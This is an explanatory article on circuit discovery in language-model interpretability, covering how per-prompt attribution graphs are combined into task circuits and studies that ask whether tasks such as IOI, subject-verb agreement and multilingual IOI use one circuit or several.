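Edge d now ranks first with 0.8, followed by c with 0.6, while a and b tie for last with 0.5. However, some cancellation is desirable. If noise gives an irrelevant edge a score of +0.3 on half of the prompts and −0.3 on the rest, its signed mean is zero but its absolute mean is 0.3, which would rank it above an edge that contributes a steady 0.2. The absolute mean also does not show whether an edge helps or hurts.

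### Counting how often a part recurs

Researchers can instead prune each prompt's graph and count how many graphs contain a given part. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define a consensus set this way. For each task, they take 1,000 prompts and keep the top-scoring nodes on each one, up to a fixed percentage of the model's nodes. If $G_i$ is the graph of prompt $i$, the consensus set at threshold $P$ is

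$$S_P = \Big\{ v : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[v \in G_i] \ge P \Big\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v \in G_i]$ is 1 if the graph contains $v$ and 0 otherwise. The set thus contains every part that appears in at least a share $P$ of the graphs. Li and Subramani apply the definition to nodes, which can be whole components or single neurons, but it works equally well for edges.

At $P = 100\%$ the consensus set is the intersection of all the graphs, and at $P = 1/n$ it is their union. In the example, any threshold above 50% gives the intersection, {c, d}. A threshold of 50% or below gives all four edges, so moving it from 50% to 51% halves the circuit.

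The intersection may contain too few edges to produce the right answer on any prompt. Edges c and d alone have a faithfulness of 0.58 on the first family and −0.25 on the second, where d pushes towards the wrong answer and nothing outweighs it. The union reproduces the model's behaviour on both families, but it doesn't show which edges work together.

The intersection and the union both become more sensitive to noise as the dataset grows. Suppose an important edge has a 99% chance of appearing in each prompt's graph, independently of the other prompts. The chance that it appears in all 1,000 graphs is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so the intersection will almost certainly miss it. By the same calculation, an irrelevant edge with a 1% chance of entering each graph by accident will almost certainly be in the union. A threshold of 90% would keep the important edge and drop the irrelevant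 one. Li and Subramani mainly report results for a 50% threshold, because at stricter thresholds the graphs of single neurons have little or nothing in common for most models and tasks.

Counting can also reduce noise in the extraction itself. A researcher can extract a circuit from each of many random samples of prompts and keep only the edges that recur in nearly all of these circuits. Rai and colleagues found such noise when they extracted circuits from two separate halves of the same kind of prompts. The circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58, which means they shared about 73% of their edges. But resampling does not separate the two families in the example. Any large sample contains about as many prompts from one family as from the other, so nearly every extraction based on signed means returns {a, b, c}, a circuit that looks stable but matches no prompt.

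### Choosing the most central graph

A task circuit can also be the graph of one actual prompt. Franco and colleagues select the graph with the smallest average distance to the others, where the distance between two graphs is 1 minus their Jaccard overlap $J$:

$$G^{*} = \arg\min_{G_i}\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \big(1 - J(G_i, G_j)\big)$$

The edges in this graph occurred together on a real prompt, but they include any that noise added on that prompt, since no averaging removes them.

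In the example, the graphs of the two families share two of four edges, so the distance between them is 0.5. Each graph is at a distance of 0 from those in its own family and 0.5 from those in the other, so every graph has an average distance of about 0.25, and the rule can return either family's graph. If the first family made up 60% of the prompts, its graphs would have an average distance of about 0.2 and the others about 0.3. The rule would then select the first family's graph, and the circuit would leave out the edge that 40% of the prompts rely on most.

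Franco and colleagues avoid this by grouping the graphs first and choosing one representative per group. They use average-linkage clustering, which starts with each graph in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose members are closest on average, stopping at a set distance. Grouping also works with averaging. Averaging the scores within each of the two families gives two circuits, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}, each of which matches its prompts exactly.

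The table shows what each rule returns in the example, with the faithfulness of the result.

| Rule | Edges | First family | Second family | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean, top three | a, b, c | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute mean, top three | c, d and a (tied with b) | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| Consensus above 50%; intersection | c, d | 0.58 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
| Consensus at 50%; union | a, b, c, d | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
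| Most central graph | a, c, d (tied with b, c, d) | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.69 |
| Grouping, then signed mean | a, c, d for one family; b, c, d for the other | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three of the rules reach a faithfulness of 1.00 on the whole dataset, but they return different edges, and only the last shows that there are two kinds of prompt.

### A circuit from two mixed tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether this can happen in real models by mixing two tasks. In one experiment, the tasks were two-number addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. They extracted three circuits from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: one from 600 addition prompts, one from 600 entity-binding prompts, and one from 600 prompts split evenly between the tasks. They built each circuit from averaged EAP-IG scores and kept 5% of the model's edges. They then measured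 each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts per task.

| Prompts used for extraction | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model solves the two tasks in different ways. But the mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on addition and outperforms the entity-binding circuit on entity binding.

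Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges also appear in the single-task circuits. Of its edges, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 28% are in both, and 2% are in neither. This suggests that the mixed data did not lead the method to some mechanism that serves both tasks.

Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit includes 28% + 15% = 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it matches that circuit's faithfulness on addition. The other 57% were therefore either unnecessary or replaceable by other edges in the mixed circuit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has roughly a million edges, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which is plenty of room for two mechanisms. If the circuits were much smaller, a mixed circuit might fail on one of the tasks.

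The pattern held in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, but a circuit from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Once IOI prompts made up 40% of the data, the mixed circuit was as faithful on IOI as a circuit from IOI prompts alone.

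Patching every edge directly gave the same pattern in GPT-2 small, so gradient estimates are not the cause. With plain EAP, which is less accurate, the pattern appeared in seven of nine pairs. One exception was the pair in the table above, where the mixed EAP circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively captured only addition. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that mixing can happen unnoticed, not that it always does.

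The experiment weakens the common inference that a circuit with high faithfulness contains a single mechanism. A high score shows that the circuit's edges are together sufficient to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. If one set of edges is sufficient for some prompts and another set for the rest, their union will usually be sufficient for all of them, unless the added edges interfere. A circuit with several mechanisms should therefore have high faithfulness too.

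Reporting faithfulness separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the problem with the circuit {a, b, c} in the earlier example, which overshoots on one family and falls short on the other. It would not have revealed a problem with the mixed circuit here, which did well on both tasks. Extracting a circuit from each group of prompts and testing it on the other group did reveal the difference, but researchers can do this only if they already know how to divide the dataset.

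### Data-driven Circuit Discovery

Rai and colleagues propose to find the groups from the model's own computation. Their framework, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), adds one step to the usual workflow. Given a dataset $D$, a grouping method $\Pi$ and an ordinary extraction method $\mathcal{F}$ such as EAP-IG, it computes

$$\{D_1, \dots, D_K\} = \Pi(D, G), \qquad C_k = \mathcal{F}(D_k) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

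where $G$ is the model's full graph. The output is $K$ circuits, along with the prompts that each one is supposed to explain. The framework leaves open how to form the groups, and Rai and colleagues expect that good groupings may take several rounds of extraction and interpretation.

They tested one automatic version, DCD-Cluster, which groups prompts with similar edge scores:

1. Compute the EAP-IG score of every edge separately for each prompt.
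2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that together hold 99% of the total absolute score. Marked edges become 1 and all others 0.
3. Compress these long lists of ones and zeros to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most.
4. Sort the prompts into $K$ clusters with k-means, which places each prompt with the nearest of $K$ cluster centres.
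5. Average the scores within each cluster and extract one circuit from each.

In the four-edge example, step 2 turns the scores into (1, 0, 1, 1) for the first family and (0, 1, 1, 1) for the second, and clustering separates them easily. However, step 2 discards the signs of the scores. If the families differed only in the sign of d's score, all prompts would have the same list and end up in one cluster, and the scores of d would cancel as before. Rai and colleagues note that step 2 is optional and that results were similar without it.

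The gap statistic can be used to choose the number of clusters, $K$. It compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be if the points were scattered at random. Rai and colleagues considered values of $K$ from 2 to 20, so their procedure always splits the dataset, even if one circuit would be enough.

#### Results on mixed tasks

Rai and colleagues first ran DCD-Cluster on mixtures of two to four tasks in three models, without task labels. Every cluster contained prompts from a single task. In GPT-2 small, a mixture of IOI and sequence completion produced four clusters of IOI prompts and three of sequences. The circuits from the IOI clusters were faithful on IOI prompts but had faithfulness close to zero on sequences, and the circuits from the sequence clusters showed the reverse. When they divided the same prompts into seven groups at random, every group contained both tasks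 and its circuit worked on both.

This is a fairly easy test, because an addition problem and a sentence about Mary and John have almost no words in common. A method that grouped prompts by their wording would probably separate them too, and the comparison with random groups does not rule this out. The results within IOI were less clear. Two clusters in GPT-2 small consisted of prompts that use "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names, but only one of the two circuits was most faithful on such prompts.

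#### Results within one task

Separating prompts within a task is harder and matters more, because researchers would use the method for this. Rai and colleagues had already compared 136 pairs of prompt variants, with both variants in a pair from the same task, by testing each variant's circuit on the other variant. In seven pairs, neither circuit transferred, which makes these pairs the strongest candidates for different mechanisms. DCD-Cluster largely separated the two variants in all seven. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

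The circuits from these clusters gave weaker support. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and partly did so in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, where at least one circuit had transferred, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

Rai and colleagues also had to supply the number of clusters in these tests. The gap statistic, which would otherwise set this number, gave a median of 10 clusters for datasets with only two or three variants, and split the prompts of a single variant across several clusters. The within-task results therefore show what DCD-Cluster can find when someone already knows the right number of groups.

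Even a clean cluster of prompts does not prove that they use a separate mechanism. Three variants of sequence completion differ in how far back the model has to look to identify the pattern. In GPT-2 small, 189 of the 196 prompts in one cluster came from the simplest variant. Yet each variant's circuit also worked on the other two, so the clustering had picked up a difference in the scores that had little effect on how well the circuits worked. For this reason, Rai and colleagues treat clusters as hypotheses.

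The method also depends on the noisy scores of single prompts, and splitting the data makes the noise worse because each circuit averages over fewer prompts. The largest mixture has 600 prompts and 11 clusters, which leaves only about 55 prompts per circuit.

Finally, a set of circuits is harder to use than a single one. A researcher has to work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common, which may have no simple description. There is also no established way to decide which circuit applies to a new prompt. To check that the circuits jointly cover the dataset, Rai and colleagues run all of them on each test prompt and count only the most faithful one. Taking the best result raises the score, as Best-of-N sampling does, so they compare it with the score of an equal number of circuits from random groups.

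## The view that a task has one circuit

Extracting one circuit per task makes sense if the model has a single mechanism for the task and each per-prompt graph is an imperfect estimate of it. Two graphs could then differ without implying a second circuit, because the extraction is noisy, the same parts were active to different degrees, or one prompt needed an extra input. The best evidence for this view comes from studies that changed the prompts considerably and still found the model using the same attention heads.

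### The original IOI circuit

The standard example of a task circuit dates from 2022, when Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small does IOI. They proposed that the model finds all the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name. In the sentence about Mary and John, "John" occurs twice, so the model outputs "Mary". Their circuit carries out these steps with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

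| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the last word, pick up these signals and steer the name movers away from "John" |
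| Name mover | 3 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backward from the model's output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only where it directly reaches certain later parts of the model. They first looked for heads that directly changed the logit difference, then for heads that changed where the first group attended, and so on. At each stage they averaged the effects over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

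They also tested the heads' roles separately. When they simulated a name mover that attended fully to one name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two of the duplicate token heads attended to earlier copies of a token even in sequences of random tokens, so they do this outside sentences about Mary and John too.

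Replacing all activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts lowered the logit difference from the full model's 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the model's performance. This percentage depends on the choice of ablation.

The circuit did less well in a test of completeness. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. A search for exceptions found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, which is most of the original logit difference. Disabling all three name movers in the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. A smaller circuit with 13 of the 26 heads also came within about 0.1 of the full model's logit difference.

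These problems do not count against the view that IOI has one circuit, because a single mechanism with backup components would produce all of them. But the evidence for this view consists of averages over prompts, and whether averaging is appropriate depends on why individual prompts differ.

### Averaging as a way to remove noise

Suppose each edge $e$ has one true effect $\mu(e)$ on the task, and extraction on prompt $i$ adds a random error:

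$$s(e; x_i) = \mu(e) + \varepsilon_i(e)$$

If the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean score over $n$ prompts has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose one edge contributes 0.2, another has no effect, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. On a single prompt, the edge with no effect would score above 0.2 about a third of the time. Over 200 prompts, the standard deviation of the mean score falls to 0.035, and a researcher can easily tell the two edges apart.

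Noise can also make graphs of the same mechanism look different. Suppose the true circuit has 300 edges, and each prompt's graph contains a random 70% of them plus 90 random edges from outside the circuit. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, two such graphs share about 147 of the 453 edges that appear in either. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.32, although the model used the same circuit for both prompts. Someone who holds the one-circuit view can therefore accept low overlap between per-prompt graphs and still recommend averaging.

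The argument fails if the errors are systematic. An extraction method that underrates an edge on every prompt will underrate it in the average too. Averaging also removes real differences if the deviations depend on the prompt, as when graphs from the same template resemble each other.

### Prompts on which the published algorithm should fail

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on prompts for which its three-step algorithm should give no answer. The prompts repeat both names, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", so the second step should discard both and leave nothing to output.

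GPT-2 small got worse on these passages. Its logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence did not in itself cause the drop, because performance improved slightly when the added sentence mentioned "John" instead of "Mary". The model still gave "Mary" the higher probability in about 77% of cases, which the algorithm does not explain.

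*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024) tests the published circuit on two variants of this kind. The DoubleIO prompts mention both names twice, and the TripleIO prompts mention the indirect object three times and the subject twice. The circuit outperformed the full model on both variants, although it should have failed on both if it implemented the three-step algorithm.

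Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the way the circuit was defined. In the published circuit, the duplicate token heads receive input only from S2, the second mention of the subject, and ablation cuts off the paths from every other word. On a DoubleIO prompt, information about the second "Mary" therefore never reaches these heads, and they flag only "John" as repeated. The researchers call this S2 hacking. The circuit gets the right answer because its list of allowed positions already determines which name to discard. The full model has no such list and does worse because it also detects that "Mary" is repeated.

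The published circuit is thus not faithful on these prompts, even though it gives the right answer. To find out how the full model solves them, Nainani and colleagues added paths from the repeated names. For DoubleIO they added ten edges, two for each of the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. For TripleIO they added the same ten, plus another ten for the third "Mary". Faithfulness was closest to 1 when the circuit had paths from exactly the words that repeat a name. The new circuits use all 26 original heads.

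This is good evidence for the one-circuit view, since the heads stayed the same on prompts that weren't used to choose them. However, it also shows that researchers can identify the right parts and still misdescribe what they do. The model can't be discarding every repeated name. Plausibly, repetition instead lowers the attention on a name by some amount, so that both names lose attention and "John" usually loses more. This would explain why the logit difference shrinks but stays positive. It also fits Wang and colleagues' observation that on such prompts the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John".

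Nainani and colleagues started from the published circuit, which made their final circuits more likely to contain the published heads. Other circuits might have been just as faithful.

### Instructions and examples

DoubleIO prompts still look much like the originals. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that pose the same task in very different ways. An instruction prompt describes the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while an example prompt demonstrates it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B had to give antonyms for the same set of words, it was four times as accurate with some prompts as with others.

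They examined 17 simple tasks and looked for attention heads whose output describes the task. They converted each head's output into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. On prompts about capital cities, for instance, some heads rank "cities" and "towns" near the top. They call these lexical task heads, as opposed to retrieval heads, which rank the answer ("Tokyo") near the top. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list of words that describe the task. It qualifies for a prompting style if it qualifies for at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

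Yang and colleagues found that instruction and example prompts shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted only prompts that the model answered correctly.

They then tested whether the shared heads did the same thing in both styles:

1. Run the model on many prompts of one style and average the output of each lexical task head. Averaging removes specific answers like "Tokyo" and keeps what the prompts have in common.
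2. Run the model on a bare prompt, such as "Japan:", that does not state the task.
3. Replace the outputs of the lexical task heads with the saved averages, multiplied by a scaling factor.
4. Measure how often the model now gives the capital.

Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from instructions or examples. Control averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though that task uses some of the same heads. The heads therefore seem to produce a signal that is specific to the task and depends little on how the prompt presents it.

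Prompts differed mainly in the strength of this signal. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the heads, and more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt had the same effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output. Yang and colleagues also boosted the heads' output on prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, which corrected some of the answers. As the boost increased, more retrieval heads produced the right answer.

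Some failures came from a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name each product's maker, but the second example also fits the task of naming its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with such ambiguous examples activated the heads for makers more weakly and the heads for countries more strongly.

Some of the variation between pruned graphs could come from differences in how strongly the same components contribute on each prompt. If a head has an attribution score of 0.9 on a prompt with ten examples and 0.2 on a prompt with one, a threshold of 0.3 keeps it in the first graph and removes it from the second. The graphs would differ even though the head has the same function on both prompts.

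Lexical task heads are only part of the mechanism. Patching them recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Earlier work identified another task signal, called a function vector, which comes from a largely separate set of heads. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that the heads producing this signal for instructions are mostly different from those producing it for examples. The 73% figure therefore applies to heads chosen because their output is readable as words, and the rest of the computation may overlap less.

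### English and Chinese

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared prompts that share even less wording by translating the IOI templates into Chinese and running both versions on BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. For 50 prompts in each language, they used information flow routes to count how often each head was important. The counts for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tenses. The 0.48 correlation shows that some of the agreement comes from heads that are important for many tasks, but the higher correlation between languages suggests that the two versions of IOI also share heads that the tense task does not need. Path patching and tests of individual heads pointed to nearly the same circuit in both languages, with the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had described.

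Zhang and colleagues found similar classes of heads in two separately trained models, GPT-2 small on English and CPM on Chinese. One difference was that CPM had no negative name movers but had a head that lowered the logit of the repeated name in another way. Because the models have no weights in common, this result shows that they learned similar algorithms but cannot show that they share a circuit.

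Reuse was only partial on the tense task, for which Zhang and colleagues used another small model, Qwen2-0.5B-instruct. The model has to change the verb in English ("Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked") but not in Chinese. A few heads that copy the verb mattered in both languages. Two other heads promote past-tense verbs, and at least one of them was often active in English but not in Chinese.

The late MLP blocks also mattered only in English. Ablating them reduced the share of English prompts on which the correct verb was the top prediction from 58% to 18%, while the Chinese share stayed at about 25%. The Chinese result is weaker evidence because the model rarely predicted the correct verb even before the ablation.

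Someone who favours the one-circuit view can describe this as a shared circuit with an extra part for English, much as DoubleIO adds input edges to the IOI circuit. This is reasonable as long as the shared part performs most of the computation. But if any difference can count as an optional part, no result could show that a task has two circuits.

### Whether a shared head does the same work

Most of this evidence consists of heads that recur, and a head can recur without performing the same function, because its output depends on its input as well as its fixed weights. Yang and colleagues report that one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words like "cities" on prompts about capitals and "companies" on prompts about manufacturers. Two graphs could both contain this head even though it carried different information in each. The induction heads in the IOI circuit are another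 example. They mainly pass the position of the first "John" to later heads rather than continue a repeated sequence.

A direct way to answer this objection is to insert a head's output from one prompt into another. If the head does the same thing on both prompts, the model should still answer the second one correctly. The patching experiment with "Japan:" tests this, and its control shows that patching the same heads is not enough when their outputs come from another task.

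Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the S-inhibition heads. When they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt that had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45, so most of the signal does not depend on the names. When they used a prompt with the same names but swapped the first "Mary" and "John", the logit difference dropped to −0.99, which means the model preferred the wrong name. The heads therefore mainly carry the position of the first "John". They do the same job for both name orders, but the position they pass on depends on the order.

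These transplants answer the objection only on average, and only for the heads that researchers have tested. Comparing how often heads are important is much weaker evidence. Suppose one head matters only when "Mary" comes first and another only when "John" does, and each order makes up half of the prompts in both languages. Each head would then be important on 50% of prompts in both English and Chinese, so the languages would match perfectly even though no prompt uses both heads.

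## The view that different prompts use different circuits

Several studies have found that per-prompt graphs from the same template are more alike than graphs from different templates, so random noise can't be the only reason they differ. The graphs fall into groups that often follow the form of the prompt, such as its wording or the order of the names. If different prompts use different circuits, averaging over all of a task's prompts blends several circuits into one.

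### Name order and wording in IOI

Franco and colleagues compared per-prompt graphs for 3,000 IOI prompts. They wrote 15 wordings, including "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" and "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Each wording came in two name orders, with 100 prompts per combination. The opening clause mentions the indirect object first in the ABBA order, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and the subject first in the BABA order.

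The study used ACC++, which looks for the signals that cause each attention weight, to trace every prompt that the model answered correctly. It then grouped the graphs by Jaccard overlap, counting an item as shared only if the same component sent a signal to the same head along the same direction. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible edges under this method, each with 64 possible directions, for a total of 658,944 possible items. If one head influences another along the third direction on one prompt and along the seventh on a second prompt, the two graphs share an edge but not a signal.

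Franco and colleagues found different results in each of the three models they tested. In GPT-2 small, the graphs split cleanly by name order into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the graphs only tended to separate by name order, and several groups mixed both orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than the two they varied.

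The same prompts were grouped differently in different models, so the groups do not simply reflect how similar the texts are. The groups became less distinct when Franco and colleagues ignored the directions and compared only edges, and even less distinct when they compared only nodes. Someone who checks only which heads recur could therefore miss much of the difference between groups.

### Different signals into the same head

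To find out what separated the groups, Franco and colleagues compared the signals that reached each head in the most central graph of each group. For each graph, they added up all the signals that reached a head from the attending position, then measured the cosine similarity between the two sums. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

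In GPT-2 small, many signals were the same for both name orders, ABBA and BABA. One head in layer 5 received almost identical signals in the two graphs. A head in layer 3 of the BABA graph received nearly the same signals as a different head in layer 4 of the ABBA graph, which suggests that the two heads do similar work. But head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the name movers in the original IOI circuit, received very different signals in the two graphs, with a negative similarity. On the side of the attended position, the similarity was close to zero.

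The descriptions of these signals suggest a reason. In the BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the original S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the final word "to", which causes head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In the ABBA prompt about Justin and Daniel, the answer is the first name, so this cue cannot identify it, and head 9.9 responds instead to more general cues about words that repeat or mirror an earlier part of the sentence. Both graphs also contain signals that mark the answer as a proper noun.

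The label "second item" has some support outside IOI. The texts that activated the signal most strongly included variable names like "a2" and "ballY" in code, and the second of two numbered proteins. However, a language model wrote the labels, and the detailed comparison uses one prompt per group. Those two prompts differ in wording as well as name order, although wording had little effect on how GPT-2 small's graphs grouped.

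The negative similarity could also be consistent with a single IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John", which depends on the name order. If the model encodes this position along one direction, with positive values for the first name and negative values for the second, a single mechanism would send opposite signals to head 9.9 on the two kinds of prompt. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the signals at the attended position should then be opposite too, but they were unrelated.

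The groups in Pythia-160M look even less like separate mechanisms. Franco and colleagues compared a prompt in which two people "were working at" a store with one in which they "were commuting to" a station. Most heads received nearly the same signals in both. The main difference was that the second prompt contains "to" twice, and the model used an extra step to mark the second "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. Two groups of graphs can be easy to tell apart even when most of the computation is the same.

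### IOI in four languages

Zhang and colleagues found that English and Chinese IOI prompts use largely the same heads, but those heads could still receive different signals. Franco and colleagues examined this with 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four wordings and both name orders. In mGPT, a multilingual model, most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages. But when they grouped the graphs by signal, the graphs split first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the other languages. In Gemma-2 2B, the graphs grouped by language, with no split by name order.

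In the version presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, Franco and colleagues report that models reuse components across languages, but they describe the signals as often specific to a language. One can therefore accept Zhang and colleagues' evidence for shared heads and still deny that the languages share a circuit, if a circuit includes the signals its parts send to one another.

Closely related languages also had more similar graphs. For each of the six language pairs, Franco and colleagues averaged the Jaccard distance between the graphs for matching prompts and compared it with published measures of how different the languages are. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with syntactic distance and 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. The figures for Gemma-2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84, while four other measures, such as geographic distance, showed no significant correlation.

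The result rests on only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call it suggestive. Three of the four languages are Romance, so three of the pairs are within that family and the other three all include English. If English graphs differed from the rest, that alone could produce a high correlation. Adding several languages from other families would make a much better test.

### Template groups in subject-verb agreement

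Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the overlap can be close to zero for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small even when researchers compare ordinary edges. These are larger units than the signals compared in the studies above.

They took 1,000 prompts from several templates and scored every edge separately on each prompt with CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG. They chose the graph size at which the average faithfulness error, the distance between a graph's faithfulness and 1, fell below 0.2, and calculated the Jaccard overlap of every pair of graphs at that size. The templates fell into two groups. Graphs overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. A two-dimensional map of the edge rankings, which does not depend on a cut-off, showed two clusters that matched these groups.

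Near-zero overlap is about what chance would give. Wu and colleagues analyzed single prompts from one agreement template, using graphs of 826 edges, or 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small. Two random graphs of that size would have an overlap of about 0.013. Hanna and colleagues often found higher overlaps between circuits for different tasks, although they averaged over many prompts and used a different scoring method.

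Noise that varies from prompt to prompt cannot explain this result, because it would also have lowered the overlap within each group. Errors that a scoring method repeats on all prompts from one template could explain it. But an error peculiar to one method is less likely, because ACC++ and CEAP work very differently and both lead to graphs that depend on the form of the prompt. Wu and colleagues also found distinct circuits for different templates on IOI and the greater-than task, and in both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small.

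The finding matters for people who want to use circuits to change a model's behaviour. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit from one prompt and patched it on another. This should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model became more likely to produce singular ones. An intervention can therefore have the opposite effect on a prompt that humans would count as the same task, though a single case cannot establish how often this happens.

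### Whether a task circuit can be complete

Wu and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A model uses different circuits for different templates of the same task.
2. People can express a task in an unlimited number of templates.
3. Researchers can therefore never examine all the templates, and an unseen one may use a circuit that they have not found.
4. A circuit that explains the model's behaviour on the whole task may thus be unattainable, and nobody can be sure what an intervention on a known circuit will do to new prompts.

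*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says in its text that finding such a circuit may be challenging or unattainable, but its abstract on ICML's website calls it "impossible".

The evidence supports the cautious version better than the strong one. Many templates may share a circuit, so an unlimited number of templates does not imply an unlimited number of circuits. The agreement templates formed only two groups, and Franco and colleagues' 30 combinations of wording and name order also formed two main groups in GPT-2 small. If the number of groups stays small as researchers add templates, a few circuits may cover nearly all of a task, but if new templates keep forming new groups, it will be hard to claim that any set of circuits is complete.

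Suppose 20 templates form two groups, and 200 more templates all fall into the same two. This would be good evidence that most similar templates belong to one of the groups, though it would not prove that template 221 does. Scientists routinely generalise from limited samples like this. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, testing a sample cannot give certainty, which matters more for interventions that must work on every possible prompt than for explanations that should hold in most cases. Wu and colleagues accept something like this reasoning in practice, since they suggest using the similarity of circuits across templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention.

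Wu and colleagues also regard the variation in circuits as a weakness of current models. They informally define a task as a set of prompts that a person can solve with a single algorithm, so one circuit should in principle be enough. A model with a separate algorithm for each template stores redundant information. They connect this to the idea that intelligence is a form of compression and argue that a more intelligent model would use fewer circuits. Their argument is about what models could do, and it assumes that the different graphs implement different algorithms.

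### Sparse training as a remedy

Giving a model fewer connections might encourage it to reuse its circuits. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights were zero and found that the circuits for individual tasks became smaller. Wu and colleagues asked whether this happened because the models had merged the circuits for different templates. Gao and colleagues had built the models for computer code, so Wu and colleagues wrote new prompts for two coding tasks, one about single and double quotation marks and one about the keywords "else" and "elif".

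As the number of non-zero weights fell, the average overlap between graphs from different templates of the same task rose substantially. But the overlap between graphs from different tasks also rose substantially, reaching a level comparable to the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. The graphs still differed by template in the sparse models.

If the models had learned a single algorithm for each task, the overlap between templates should have risen more than the overlap between tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the parts of sparse models may instead become more polysemantic, with each part doing several unrelated jobs. Two templates could then use the same parts for different algorithms. They do not find strong evidence that sparsity solves the problem, and they leave separating the two explanations to future work.

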